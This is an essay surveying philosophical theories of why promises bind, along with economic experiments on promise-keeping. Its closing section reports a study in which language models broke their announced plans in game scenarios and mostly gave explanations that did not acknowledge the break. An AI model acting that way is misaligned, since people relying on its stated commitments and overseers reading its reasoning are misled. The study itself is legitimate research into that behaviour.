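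Margaret Gilbert agrees with Hume that one person's will cannot create an obligation, but argues that a promise involves the wills of two people. *So Close and Yet So Far* (Salice and Massin 2025) sets out her account. When Ana and Ben each openly express readiness to commit themselves together to a plan for Ana to take the letters, they create a single joint commitment. Ana can drop a personal decision whenever she likes, but neither of them can drop a joint commitment alone, so she owes it to Ben to take them unless he agrees otherwise. Gilbert does not regard this as a moral obligation, and accepts that even a promise to do something wicked creates it, although morality then outweighs it. Salice and Massin object that the promisee need not take part. In their example, Laura wants to keep up her jogging, so she promises her flatmate Sam, who is washing up, that she will go for a run at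 five. He goes on washing up without a word. They think she is bound and that he could later hold her to it, although he has committed himself to nothing.

They prefer the view of the German philosopher Adolf Reinach, who held in 1913 that a claim and an obligation follow from the nature of a promise, so nobody should expect a substantive explanation of how they arise. This view avoids both bootstrapping and regress. But readers who found Ross's appeal to self-evidence unsatisfying will probably feel the same about Reinach's appeal to essences.

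Stephen Darwall starts from an authority that people have before they promise anything. Suppose a man is standing on your foot. You could point out that it hurts, which gives him the same kind of reason to move that any bystander has to help, since the world would be better without the pain. Or you could demand that he get off, appealing to your authority over your own foot and his accountability to you. Darwall calls the reason this demand gives him second-personal. On his account, promising draws on the same authority to make claims on one another. By promising, Ana gives Ben the authority to demand what he could previously only request, and her reason to go is no longer just that his sister would be better off with the letters. This explains well why the duty is owed to Ben. It helps less with bootstrapping, since a sceptic can accept that Ben has authority over his own foot and still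 ask how he acquired authority over how Ana spends her afternoon.

### Wanting the right to decide

If there is a power to promise, one would expect it to serve something that people need or want. Owens says that people have an information interest in knowing what others will do, and he thinks that Hume, Sidgwick and Scanlon all explain promises by it. People also have an authority interest in having the right to decide what others do, and Owens argues that promising exists to serve this interest.

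Owens argues partly by comparing promises with predictions. Suppose a guest will enjoy a party only if a certain woman stays away. She reassures him that, although she would love to come, her doctor says a vaccine will keep her in bed for the next two days. This is excellent information, probably more reliable than a statement of her intentions. If the doctor turns out to be wrong, she might have to warn the guest, but she is free to go to the party. Had she promised to stay away, a warning would not be enough. Owens sees no reason why the promise would bind her to stay away when the prediction does not, if promises bound people only because others want accurate information.

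A promise can even make the promised act less likely, because some people hate to be bound. A passenger who knows this about a driver might sensibly settle for "I'm planning to take you home", since the driver could resent having promised and back out at the first small obstacle. If the passenger insists on a promise anyway, he gains a right to the lift but has less reason to expect it.

Owens thinks people often want this right for its own sake. Suppose the driver promises to drive the passenger, and later realises that a long walk would do him good. If she had only stated an intention, she might reasonably change her mind. Because she promised, he decides whether she must drive him, and he can insist even for a bad reason. This explains why a promisor normally cannot escape by giving notice, since she would be taking back the decision she had handed over. It also explains why Ben can release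 Ana, and why Owens thinks he must accept her promise before it binds.

A harder case is the smoker who asks the only tobacconist in town to promise never to sell him cigarettes again, whatever he says later. He seems to be asking for a promise from which he cannot release the tobacconist. Owens replies that most people would be unsure whether the tobacconist wrongs the smoker by giving in. He says the theory explains this uncertainty, since it is unclear whether to respect the authority of the man who has given up or of the man who now wants a cigarette.

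### Wrongs that harm no interest

Suppose Ana ignores Ben and goes to the sale. On Owens's view, she has not damaged Ben's authority interest, because Ben wanted the right to decide and still had it when she ignored him. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Owens's later book, *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012), the authority interest is an interest in a breach counting as a wrong if the promisee says so, not an interest in promises being kept.

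Owens therefore needs the idea of a bare wronging, an act that wrongs someone without harming anybody's interests. Most broken promises do harm some interest. Ben's plans are spoiled and his sister misses her letters. But if Ana wronged Ben only by causing such harms, his right to decide would add nothing. So Owens accepts that she would wrong Ben even if the letters no longer mattered to anybody, unless he had released her. The usual examples of bare wrongings are broken promises that nobody relied on.

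The reviewer points out that practice theorists can also allow for bare wrongings. A social practice works only if participants can see whether others are following it, so its rules cannot depend on hidden or very unusual circumstances. Even an excellent rule will therefore sometimes apply when following it benefits nobody. A father who has lost interest in his grown-up children may still have a duty to keep in touch, although they would not mind if he stopped. The point is fair, and Owens is closer to the practice theorists than he may seem, since he holds that the power to promise exists only where people recognise it.

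Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, doubts that the special interests behind this theory are interests at all. He concentrates on Owens's treatment of consent, using an example from Arthur Ripstein. An intruder enters your house without damaging the lock, naps in your bed wearing a hairnet and clean pyjamas, and leaves no trace. He has wronged you but done you no harm. Owens explains this by saying that you have an interest in such acts wronging you unless you consent to them. Healey compares this to claiming that a man who sings a nursery rhyme wrongs a stranger on another continent because the stranger has an "interest" in his not singing. We would want to know how the singing makes the stranger's life go worse. Likewise, Healey sees no reason to think that our lives go better merely because certain acts count as wrongs. Without independent evidence for the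 supposed interest, appealing to it does not explain why the intruder wrongs you.

He adds that the theory implies too many wrongs. On this theory, a surgeon who operates without consent wrongs the patient twice, by violating the interest-based rule about consent and by harming the patient's more familiar interests, such as health or control over his own life.

In the case of promises, Owens does have some independent evidence. The driver who would rather not promise may fully expect to give the lift, and may expect the passenger to release her whenever she had a good reason to change her plans. She still minds who has the right to decide, which is hard to explain if people care only about what will actually happen. This doesn't quite show that having the right makes the passenger's life go better, however, and some people, including Murphy, don't believe they have any wish for such a right.

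Healey also shows how to do without it, by rejecting the assumption that an act can wrong someone only by setting back one of their interests. On a view like Scanlon's, your interests in privacy and control support a principle against entering your house uninvited, and an intruder wrongs you by violating that principle, even if the intrusion sets back none of your interests. Similarly, ordinary interests in being able to plan and rely on each other could support the principle that promises bind, and Ana would then wrong Ben by breaking her promise even when he had nothing to lose.

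### Promises between equals

Shiffrin bases the power to promise on what decent relationships require. In her example of the two friends and the move to another city, the keener friend has several unhealthy options if the other doesn't promise to move. She can make the move more attractive, make staying behind worse for him, withdraw first to protect herself, or keep arguing. It wouldn't help for him to announce ever firmer intentions or make a vow to himself, because the decision would still be his. If he promises, the decision passes to her, and it would even be a little rude of her to keep giving him reasons to move.

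Children's interest in promises supports the view that promises bind because they were made. Children ask even devoted parents for promises, and remember them tenaciously. Shiffrin argues that they do this because parents control most of what happens to a child, and a promise gives the child an acknowledged say over one thing.

Her argument assumes that people are capable of at least minimally decent relationships, whatever their society's conventions. If such relationships require the power to promise, people must have that power independently of those conventions.

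Murphy is not convinced that friends need the power to promise. He suspects they could manage by caring about each other's interests, including any losses from relying on what the other said. Shiffrin replies that duties about reliance already presuppose something like the power to promise. A speaker can avoid these duties by adding "but don't count on it", and she asks how words could cancel a duty if they could not create one. But the added words might work just by making it unreasonable to rely on the speaker, which would require no special power.

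She admits that although she has argued that people must have the power, she has not directly explained how it is possible. For readers troubled by this, she suggests a more general principle, that it is normally wrong to invite someone's trust and then act inconsistently with the invitation. This resembles Friedrich and Southwood's view, except that Ana could wrong Ben even if he neither trusted her nor accepted her invitation.

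### The value of the power and the duty in each case

In theories of this kind, as Liberman describes them, the duty comes from exercising the power to promise, and that power exists because it is valuable for people to have. Raz likewise separated the justification for a power's existence from the justification for using it on a given occasion. Wills have the same structure. It is good that people can leave their property to whomever they choose, but whether a particular nephew inherits the house depends on what his uncle signed, not on whether the nephew would make the best use of it.

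This account grants that promising is valuable because it serves human interests, which almost nobody denied. A forward-looking philosopher might say that this concedes the case, but Ana still could not work out on Friday what she owes Ben by looking at what will happen next. If they both remember a promise she never made, she has not used the power to promise and has no promissory duty, even if the future would be just the same. On Owens's version, the good that justifies the power is Ben's authority interest, which is satisfied once he has the right to decide. Ana would not set that interest back by breaking her promise and going to the sale.

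Raz's version is more vulnerable to Smart's objection about rule worship. If the power to bind oneself is desirable because of what people can do with it, why should Ana honour the promise when none of those benefits is at stake? Raz can answer that people who felt free to reopen the question every time would not have the power at all. That explains what the power would have to be like without showing that anyone has it.

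### From a good rule to a real power

Murphy mainly objects to this gap. In law and other institutions with rules, the rules determine which powers exist. If a university's rules let the dean suspend students, she has that power even if a committee would make better decisions. Raz's test of desirability only helps there to distinguish powers from other acts that change people's legal position. But in morality, where there are no accepted rules to consult, Raz treats the fact that a power would be desirable as enough to show that it exists.

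Donald Regan had already accused Raz of arguing that something is so because it would be good if it were. Raz replied that this is sometimes a respectable way to argue about duties. He argued that if there were a duty to give to charity, people would give, and since their giving is good, we may conclude, other things being equal, that they have the duty. Murphy answers that people give because they believe they have a duty, and the belief would have the same effect even if it were false.

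Murphy thinks Raz has confused moral argument with legislation. A legislator, unlike a philosopher, can bring a rule into force, and so can choose it for its good effects. Murphy illustrates this with two farmers, Bert and Kurt. On Sunday they agree that Kurt will help Bert on Monday and Bert will help Kurt on Tuesday. Later that day Kurt learns that his nephew can help him, so he calls the deal off. Bert has made no other arrangements and has lost only a pleasant prospect, while Kurt, if bound, would have to do an unnecessary day's work. Looking only at these two men, Murphy finds nothing desirable in Kurt's being bound. The benefits of binding promises appear only when one considers, as Hume advised, a whole society in which people make and keep them.

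He may be judging the farmers at too late a stage. When they made the agreement, each might well have wanted the other to be unable to withdraw, since otherwise neither could stop worrying about his harvest. But this shows only that the power would have been useful to them, and Murphy objects that usefulness cannot make it real.

A better reply is to argue from what people are like rather than from what would be good for them. Murphy accepts in principle that if autonomous agents must be able to bind themselves, and people are autonomous agents, then people can bind themselves. But he denies that autonomous agents must have this power, because he can imagine creatures who choose freely and give or refuse consent but cannot bind themselves for the future. He is probably right that such creatures would be autonomous. It is less obvious that they could be friends on equal terms, so defenders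 of the power do better to rely on Shiffrin's argument than on a general appeal to autonomy.

Murphy's own position also has a drawback. He thinks people believe that promisors owe a moral duty to promisees in particular partly because promisees usually rely on the promise, and he agrees that causing someone to rely on you can create a duty to that person. But if Ana breaks her promise to Ben and he has not relied on it at all, Murphy must say that she wrongs him only under the rules of a convention, just as a player who moves out of turn wrongs her opponent under the rules of a game.

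## Promises on which nobody relies

Every forward-looking account faces some form of Murphy's difficulty with a promisee who has not relied on the promise. Philosophers test these accounts by describing promises that lack one or more of the usual effects and asking whether the promisor is still bound. It is easy to leave an effect in by mistake. Lawyers call a contract "wholly executory" when nobody has yet paid for it or relied on it, and Open Casebook's *Grounds for Enforcement* argues that any liability for such a contract must rest on the promise itself. But the first ground it offers is that a breach would disappoint expectations, which is still an effect.

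### Five cases

A man dying on a desert island asks his only companion to promise that his savings will go to his old sailing club. She promises, and after his death she returns home and finds that a hospital could do more good with the money. He can no longer feel let down, and nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it would not make anyone less trusting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, P. H. Nowell-Smith, Jan Narveson and James Cargile discussed cases of this kind in the 1950s and 1960s, when critics used them against act-utilitarians. The man did expect her to keep the promise, and perhaps died more peacefully because of it, but he has that benefit whatever she does with the money.

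Breaking an ordinary deathbed promise can still disappoint someone. Suppose a woman promises her dying father, with her brothers in the room, that she will never sell his piano. If she sells it after he dies, her brothers will be there to be disappointed, though he will not. His death does mean that he can no longer release her from the promise.

Scanlon's profligate pal has broken so many promises that when he asks a friend for a loan and promises to repay it, the friend does not believe him. The friend therefore never expects repayment, though he is alive and probably wants his money back. The loan complicates the example a little, because borrowers seem to owe the money whether or not they promise to repay it. The example is clearer if the pal promises something he would not otherwise owe, such as help with painting a fence.

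Some promisors can break their word without harming themselves. Liberman mentions a traveller who cons the people of a remote town out of their cash, promises to pay them back, and disappears. That is a problem for anyone who explains promises by the promisor's self-interest, but the townspeople have still lost their money and know it. Other breaches are never discovered. Suppose Ben goes abroad for a month and Ana promises to put fresh flowers on his mother's grave each week, but she never goes. The flowers would have withered before his return, so he comes home and thanks her. He still trusts her and feels no disappointment, but he wanted flowers on the grave and there were none.

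Finally, some promisees cannot form the expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nick Leonard's argument about small children and people with severe cognitive limitations. They cannot rely on a promise, but intuitively, promises to them should still be kept. A man might promise his severely disabled sister that he will visit every Sunday. She does not understand what he has said, but she enjoys his visits.

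### Who is bound, on which view

The table shows whether, on each view, the promisor has a promissory duty in addition to any reason to do the act for the good it does. It assumes that the pal's friend wants what the pal promised him.

| Case | Results, act by act | Results, by rule | Practice (fairness) | Expectation | Act itself (Ross) | Act itself (Owens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert island | no | yes | yes | disputed | yes | disputed |
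| Deathbed, with witnesses | weak | yes | yes | disputed | yes | disputed |
| Profligate pal | no | yes | yes | mostly no | yes | yes |
| Undiscovered breach | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Incapable promisee | no | probably | probably | no | probably | only by proxy |

Rule-consequentialists and practice theorists handle these cases well because their theories don't require each breach to cause harm. A rule that released people from their promises once the promisee had died would leave the dying with no assurance worth having, and the survivor on the island used the practice of promising as much as anyone does. The case of the incapable promisee is less certain, because it depends on whether the best rules, or the actual ones, cover promises to people who cannot accept them.

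The pal is a harder case for the expectation account than the dead are. Liberman quotes Berislav Marušić's point that, on this account, a promisor who doesn't create an expectation incurs no obligation. A person could then avoid being bound by future promises by breaking enough of his present ones, and Liberman thinks it would be "problematic indeed" if being known as unreliable justified a breach. Friedrich and Southwood can partly avoid this problem, because on their view the pal is bound if his friend accepts his invitation to trust him, even with doubts. They cannot give this answer if the friend just laughs and hands over the money without accepting the invitation.

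Read literally, Scanlon's Principle F still binds the survivor in the desert island case, though people usually count the case against the expectation account too, because a dead man expects nothing. The principle's conditions concern what the promisee wanted and believed when he received the assurance, and the man on the island met them all. After that, only his consent could free the survivor, and he can no longer give it. It is harder to explain why the principle should bind her, since its purpose was to provide assurance and he has already had all he will ever need. A defender can answer that he would not have been assured by someone who thought herself free as soon as he died. On that answer, the survivor's duty depends on an expectation that ended with his death.

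Owens's view also has difficulty here, which is more surprising because it makes the act of promising itself the reason. On his account the survivor gave the promisee the right to decide, and Liberman objects that once the promisee is dead nobody is left to hold that right. James Stacey Taylor has made a similar objection. Perhaps the duty stays as it was when the promisee died, with nobody able to cancel it, but then Owens has to explain whom the survivor wrongs by giving the money to the hospital. His view also requires the promisee to accept the promise, which the disabled sister cannot do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ingrid Albrecht suggests that a promisor who is already responsible for the promisee can accept on that person's behalf, as parents do when they promise a young child a good education. That may cover a brother who looks after his sister, but not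 a stranger who makes her the same promise.

Liberman takes gaps like these as a reason to look for what all promises have in common. She proposes that a promise expresses a resolution, conditional on the promisee's acceptance. A resolution is an intention robust enough to withstand temptation and better offers. Resolving to do something commits a person to doing it, other things being equal, and anyone who publicly expresses a resolution takes on that commitment, even if she has not really resolved. The survivor and the pal both expressed resolutions, so both are bound, whatever anyone expects. The theory still leaves out Leonard's promisees, because it too requires acceptance. It is also not obvious why abandoning a resolution should wrong somebody else. People who drop a resolution for no good reason may be weak or inconsistent, but the survivor seems to do something worse if she ignores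 what the dying man asked of her.

### Explaining the cases away

The simplest forward-looking reply is that some of these promises do not bind. In *Are There Duties To The Dead?*, Ott imagines that Mrs White spent much of her working life building up a small laundromat, and that her son Jimmy inherits it and wonders whether he must keep it going. Ott argues that nobody has duties to the dead, because Mrs White no longer exists and there is no good answer to the question of who Jimmy would owe the duty to. Jimmy made no promise, which makes it easier to agree that he may sell. If he had promised his mother, one could answer that he owes the duty to the woman she was, who existed when he made the promise. Ott's argument also applies only to the dead, whereas the profligate pal's friend is alive and can complain for himself.

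Another reply accepts that the survivor has a duty but explains it by the dead man's interests. Many people think that someone whose friends secretly despise him is worse off for it, even if he never finds out. If things can go badly for a person without his noticing, it might be bad for the man on the island if his savings go to a hospital he never cared about. People have long disputed whether events after someone's death can affect how well his life went, but suppose they can. Now imagine a second dying man who wants just as strongly for his money to go to the club, and who mentions this without asking for a promise. His interest is the same. If the survivor owes the first man more than the second, the interest does not explain the difference. A forward-looking philosopher can say that the survivor owes both men the same, but few people would find that natural.

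One could also reply that a secret breach affects the promisor's character and leads to other breaches, but Woods's case of the ugly plant already undermines most of that reply. The rest fails if the survivor has a weak heart and will die the day after she gives the money away. A better version concerns what sort of person it is good to be. Alastair Norcross, who also doubts that the usual counterexamples survive scrutiny, proposes a form of consequentialism in which people do not decide by applying the theory. The survivor may then be right to be someone who pays the club without calculating the consequences, even though giving the money to the hospital was the better act. This explains why most people would think well of her, but it still implies that she acted wrongly in keeping her promise.

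That leaves the possibility that the intuitions are mistaken and come from habit. People learn to keep promises in situations where breaking them nearly always lets somebody down, so breaking one may well still feel wrong when a philosopher stipulates that nobody will be let down. Hume's account of how education extends moral disapproval to every breach would explain this. On his account, people would have the intuition whether or not it was true, which is a reason to trust it less. But if the feeling were only a habit, we would expect it to persist in every unusual case, and in some it goes away very quickly.

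### A reason that was there before the promise

Riedener and Schwind describe such a case. Karen collects wooden ship models, and Leo, delighted that she shares his passion, promises her his model of HMS *Beagle*. She then loses all interest in ships and would only leave the model in her attic. If she still insists on having it, on a whim, Riedener and Schwind think Leo is free to ignore her. Most people would probably agree, even though he made the promise and she has not released him from it.

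They explain this by what they call the point of a promise. When Ana promises Ben to take the letters, she communicates, usually implicitly, a reason for taking them that does not depend on the promise and that concerns Ben himself, such as his welfare, his wishes or his autonomy. Here the reason is that he wants his sister to have them. The promise gives this reason more weight and also protects it, in Raz's sense, by excluding some of the reasons against going. It does not add a separate reason. If the original reason disappears, as it did when Karen lost interest in ships, there is no reason left for the promise to strengthen or protect.

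This also explains why the violinist's duty weakens as her neighbour goes deaf, and why a yellow jacket will do as well as a red one. Riedener and Schwind allow a substitute only if it clearly serves the point of the promise at least as well as the promised act, so Ana may not do just anything that would please Ben as much as the delivery. Suppose you promised to meet a friend at the pub to cheer him up after a bad week. Sending him some Led Zeppelin records instead would not be enough, because he could reasonably prefer the evening out.

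Riedener and Schwind's case against bare wrongings, where a breach harms nobody's interests, depends partly on whether a promise multiplies the weight of a reason or adds to it. Suppose that, before any promise, passing on someone's regards has a weight of 1 and looking after an imprisoned friend's daughter has a weight of 100. If a promise doubles the weight, the two duties weigh 2 and 200, whereas if it adds a fixed 1, they weigh 2 and 101. Riedener and Schwind think the promise to the prisoner makes far more difference than the promise about the regards, which favours multiplication. On that view, a promise to do something that matters to nobody creates no duty, because any multiple of 0 is 0. Ross's rule that a promised benefit is n times as binding as an unpromised one gives the same result when there is no benefit.

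The comparison is not quite fair, because in the example the friend promises to look after the child only after weeks of reflection, whereas people promise to pass on regards without thinking. Riedener and Schwind allow that solemn promises bind more strongly, so someone who thinks promises add weight could say that the promise about the child added more because it was more solemn. They reply, correctly, that a theory combining adding and multiplying is more complicated, but simplicity is a modest advantage.

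Riedener and Schwind also argue that an openly pointless promise is not a promise at all. If Yuri tells Zora that there is no reason to count the blades of grass in his garden but that he promises to count them, they think he has failed to promise, much as someone who says "I don't know that it will snow, but I guess so" has failed to assert that it will. This seems right about Yuri. But a promisee who took him up on it would presumably want the grass counted, and on their view another person's harmless wish is already a reason, so the promise would have a point. They also allow that a promisee may care only about the moral position the promisor gains by keeping his promise. Suppose two friends promise each other to exercise. His health may do nothing for her, but if he exercises he will be entitled to look down on her when she doesn't, and she may want that as motivation. Since a promise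 can so easily have a point, Riedener and Schwind will disagree with Owens about rather few actual promises. They still disagree about Ben's wish to have the right to decide. Owens thinks that wish is enough, whereas they insist that Ana must also have some independent reason to do the thing for Ben's sake.

### Whether any case removes every interest

None of the five cases does so as described. The man on the island had a wish about his savings, Ben wanted flowers on the grave, and the disabled sister enjoys the visits. A promise can leave an obligation even when the promisor thinks its purpose is imaginary. In one of Riedener and Schwind's examples, a devout woman promises to help baptise a friend's daughter, for the good of the child's soul, and then loses her faith. They think she still owes her friend that help if he could reasonably go on believing in the baptism after hearing all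 her arguments. By the same reasoning, a son who promised his dying mother to have masses said for her would not be released merely because he had stopped believing in them.

The profligate pal example removes every other reason to repay only if we add, as the reviewer of Owens in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews does, that the friend who lent the money doesn't care about repayment or would be better off without it. The reviewer thinks the promise still binds, because it would make sense of the pal's decision to repay, and might be the only thing that could. But an act can make sense without being a duty, and a friend who truly doesn't care could easily release the pal from the promise. If we still feel that the pal shouldn't just forget about the money, that may mostly be because we think he ought to ask first.

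So a reader who accepts the intuitions about the dying man, the grave and the disabled sister has good reason to reject the act-by-act account. Anyone who thinks the pal is bound must also give up the idea that a promise binds only if the promisee believes it. But these intuitions don't yet establish a bare wronging, because the best rule, fairness or Ross's duty of fidelity could still explain the duties. The more telling comparison is between the man who obtained a promise and the man who only mentioned his wish. If the survivor owes the first man more, the promise adds to the reason that each man's wish gave her.

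A philosopher can reject these intuitions without accepting that promises bind because of what follows. Someone who thinks the survivor may give the money to the hospital, and that the pal owes nothing, has concluded that a promise needs a living promisee who believes it. Those could be conditions for making a binding promise without explaining why it is wrong to break one. A marriage likewise needs two living people, but their being alive doesn't explain what they owe each other. Riedener and Schwind reject bare wrongings, yet they hold that a past promise makes a present reason weightier. On their view, if Ana and Ben remember a promise about the letters that was never made, she has the same reason to take them as anyone else who could do Ben a favour, and it is no weightier.

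## Experiments on why promises are kept

Economists have tried to separate a promise from the expectation that usually comes with it, using experiments with real people and small sums of money. A philosopher can do this by stipulating that the promisee expects nothing, as in the case of the profligate pal. The economists study why people keep promises, not why they ought to, and have mostly compared two explanations.

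One explanation is that people feel bad about giving someone less than that person expected, a motive economists call guilt aversion. A guilt-averse person's choice depends on her second-order belief, which is what she thinks the other person expects. On this explanation, a promise affects the promisor only by raising the promisee's expectations. If Ana were purely guilt-averse, she would be just as keen to take the letters when Ben expected them only because a friend had wrongly told him she was coming.

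The other explanation is that people care about having given their word, and would want to keep a promise even if it had raised nobody's expectations. Vanberg points out that guilt may play a part here too. People would then feel guilty about failing to do what they are obliged to do, rather than about falling short of what someone thinks will happen, as in the first explanation.

### Messages in a trust game

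Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, had students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, play a two-person game. If player A chooses "Out", each player gets $5. If she chooses "In", player B chooses between "Don't Roll", which gives him $14 and her nothing, and "Roll", which gives him $10, while a die roll determines whether she gets $12 (with probability 5/6) or nothing. If she ends up with nothing, she cannot tell whether B chose "Don't Roll" or the die was unlucky.

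Guilt aversion makes a definite prediction about B. Rolling is worth $10 to A on average, so if B thinks she expects him to roll with probability τ, he thinks she expects 10τ dollars. By not rolling he falls short of this by the whole amount. Let γ be his sensitivity to guilt. Not rolling is then worth 14 − 10γτ to him and rolling is worth 10, so he rolls if

γτ > 0.4.

If γ is 0.6, for example, he rolls when τ is 0.8 but not when it is 0.5. A promise could therefore change what he does by making him think A expects more of him, even if the payments stay the same.

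The five versions of the game involved 230 pairs in total. In the version just described, 44% of the Bs rolled when nobody could send messages, and 67% did when B could first write A a note. In another version "Out" paid each player $7, so A had less to gain by trusting B, and notes from B raised the share of Bs who rolled from 25% to 49%. Notes from A to B made no significant difference. Among the Bs who could write, 79% of those who promised to roll, or said they would, did so, compared with 33% of the others.

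Afterwards the players guessed what the others had done or expected, and earned money for good guesses. In every version, the Bs who rolled gave higher guesses of what the As had expected of them than the other Bs gave. In the $5 version with notes from B, their guesses averaged 73%, compared with 45% for the other Bs. Guilt aversion predicts this, but it is also possible that someone who rolls assumes that most people do, and that the As know it. His choice would then explain his belief, rather than the reverse. Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

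The Bs also chose whether to promise, and those who already meant to roll may have been more willing to promise. The two groups' beliefs also differ less than one would expect if beliefs alone explained the difference in rolling. The Bs who promised put the As' expectations at 63% on average and the others put them at 55%, but the two groups' rates of rolling were 46 points apart.

Charness and Dufwenberg still preferred guilt aversion to a fixed dislike of lying as an explanation, partly because Bs with the same second-order beliefs were no more likely to roll when they could write a note than when they could only receive one. *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008) reports a later experiment in which B could send only a ready-made promise or nothing. The players behaved much as they had when no messages were possible. This seems to count against the idea that people simply care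 about keeping their word, though sending a ready-made sentence may hardly feel like giving it.

Some players might have kept their promises to impress the experimenters. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* (2011) reports a double-blind repeat of the experiment, which normally means that not even the experimenters can tell who chose what. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals, so worry about outside observers probably does not explain the results.

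### Switching partners after the promise

To find out whether the promise matters apart from the belief, an experimenter has to change one without changing the other. Vanberg did this with 192 students in Jena, Germany, in six sessions of eight rounds. In each round, two people exchanged short messages before learning which of them would be the "dictator", who would make the decision. The dictator then faced B's choice from the Santa Barbara game, with euros in place of dollars. Most people used the messages to promise to roll if chosen.

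After the messages, the computer assigned half of the dictators a new partner, who had been talking to somebody else. The dictators learned of the switch, but the recipients knew only that it happened half the time. The dictators could also read their new partner's earlier conversation, and in 96% of cases they did. So a dictator might face someone who expected her to roll because another person had promised to. These dictators knew they had made no promise to their new partner, unlike Ana when she and Ben misremember a promise.

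The table shows how often dictators rolled. The figures in brackets are their second-order beliefs, on a scale from 0 (the recipient is sure they won't roll) to 1 (the recipient is sure they will).

| | Same partner | New partner, whom someone else had promised | New partner with no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator had promised to roll | 73% (0.80) | 54% (0.76) | 52% (0.62) |
| Dictator had not promised | 52% (0.60) | 54% (0.70) | 56% (0.58) |

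Dictators who had made a promise rolled much more often for the person they had promised than for a new partner who had received the same promise from someone else. Their beliefs about what the recipient expected differed only slightly between the two cases, and not statistically significantly. Dictators with new partners thought the partner expected more of them if the partner had received a promise, but they were no more likely to roll.

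The switch also tests whether the 73% arose because generous people make more promises. If so, dictators who had promised should also have been more generous to new partners than dictators who had not, but they were not. Liking a partner after chatting with them does not seem to explain the result either, because dictators who had made no promise treated old and new partners much alike, though only 75 of their decisions involved an old partner.

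Overall, dictators rolled in 69% of cases when they kept their partner and in 54% when they did not. Because the same people played repeatedly, Vanberg treated each session as a single observation, so his main test has only six data points. But his reported test statistic is the largest possible with six sessions, so the difference went the same way in every session.

Vanberg concluded that people have a preference for keeping promises as such. Second-order beliefs still predicted rolling in his data after he controlled for promises and switching, which could be an objection to his conclusion. He replies that this may again be because people who roll assume that others expected it.

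### Changing what the promisee expects

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, noticed that nobody had tested guilt aversion where it seems most likely to matter, between someone who makes a promise and the person who receives it. When Vanberg's dictators faced someone whose expectations they had not raised by promising, they had no promise to that person to break. Ederer and Stremitzer wanted to keep the promise between two people intact and vary only how much the promisee expected from it.

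They had 280 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play a related game. The dictator writes to the recipient, who can then end the game with $2 for each of them or stay in. If he stays in, the dictator may get a chance to give up as much as $4 of her $14, in whole dollars, and he gets $3 for each dollar she gives up. She gets that chance with probability 5/6 if the game uses a "reliable" random device and 1/6 if it uses an "unreliable" one. Both players learn which device they have, but only the dictator learns at that point whether she can give anything.

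If a recipient is certain that the dictator will give him the full $12 when she can, he expects $10 on average with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one. When the dictator finds that she can pay, her promise and her options are the same with either device, and only the recipient's expectations differ. She cannot blame bad luck for not paying, because he will find out at the end whether she could have paid.

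Dictators who had made a promise gave the recipient $7.08 on average with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one, a statistically significant difference. The device had no significant effect on how much dictators gave if they had sent a message without a promise or no message at all.

The promisee's expectations matter to people who have promised him something, but not very much. Making the promised payment five times as likely raised the amount they gave by about 9%. Ederer and Stremitzer say they would not expect a large effect among strangers at computer terminals, and they estimate that slightly less than half of their participants were not guilt-averse at all.

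There are two reasons for caution. First, each dictator said what she would do with each device, which may have suggested that her answers ought to differ, although Ederer and Stremitzer cite a similar result from an experiment that avoided this. Second, the dictators chose whether to promise, so those who did may have been people who already cared about others' expectations, in which case promising did not make them care.

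### How both results can hold

The two experiments are compatible if expectations matter only in some cases. Ederer and Stremitzer suggest that people mind disappointing an expectation mainly, or only, when their own promise supports it, which they call conditional guilt aversion. A promisor may feel responsible because she caused the expectation, or the promise may create a personal link that makes her notice the expectation more. On this account, the dictators in Vanberg's experiment who were switched to new partners ignored those partners' expectations because someone else had raised them.

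A simple formula makes it easier to see what each experiment shows. Suppose breaking a promise costs the promisor

P × (k + gE).

Suppose a person's reluctance to break a promise is P(k + gE), where P is 1 if she made the promise and 0 if she did not, and E is what the other person expects. The number k is how much she minds breaking her word as such, and g is how much she minds disappointing each unit of an expectation she raised herself. Vanberg kept E roughly constant and changed P from 1 to 0, which removes both k and gE, so his result shows that their sum is greater than zero. Ederer and Stremitzer kept P at 1 and changed E, which changes only gE, so their result shows that g is greater than zero.

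Neither result shows that k is greater than zero, because we would see both if people cared only about expectations they had raised by promising. That is close to the motive Scanlon's Principle F requires. Vanberg's data therefore don't establish his conclusion that people care about keeping promises as such, though they do show that people care who made the promise.

Measuring k requires promisees who expect almost nothing. The unreliable device comes fairly close, since even a completely trusting recipient expected only $2 on average. Dictators who had promised still gave $6.48, while those who had not promised gave about $4.60, averaged over both devices. This suggests that k is positive, but the dictators who promised may simply have been more generous people. A better experiment would randomly vary both who has promised and how much the promisee expects. Economists have since run experiments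 designed to vary the two separately, but still disagree about how much each contributes.

### Language models and assigned announcements

Researchers have also begun to test whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots, do what they say they will do. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from six developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They used six standard games, each played once by three to five players. In one game, fishermen share a lake that collapses if their total catch is too large. In another, diners split the bill equally and each chooses a cheap or an expensive dish.

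The prompt gave a model the rules, told it what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, and asked what it would actually do and why. The researchers went systematically through the possible announcements, asked five times in each situation, and took the most common answer. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of situations, with rates for individual models ranging from 29% to 68%.

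A second model then rated the explanations for 20,428 of these departures by how much awareness they showed of departing from the announcement. About half did not mention the announcement. Another 30% acknowledged the change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering". About 12% contained strategic reasoning, for instance about whether other players would keep to their announcements, and only about 5% were classed as using explicit words like "lie" or "break promise". The share that did not mention the announcement varied widely by model. It was 83% for GPT-5-mini and 19% for the larger of the two Qwen models.

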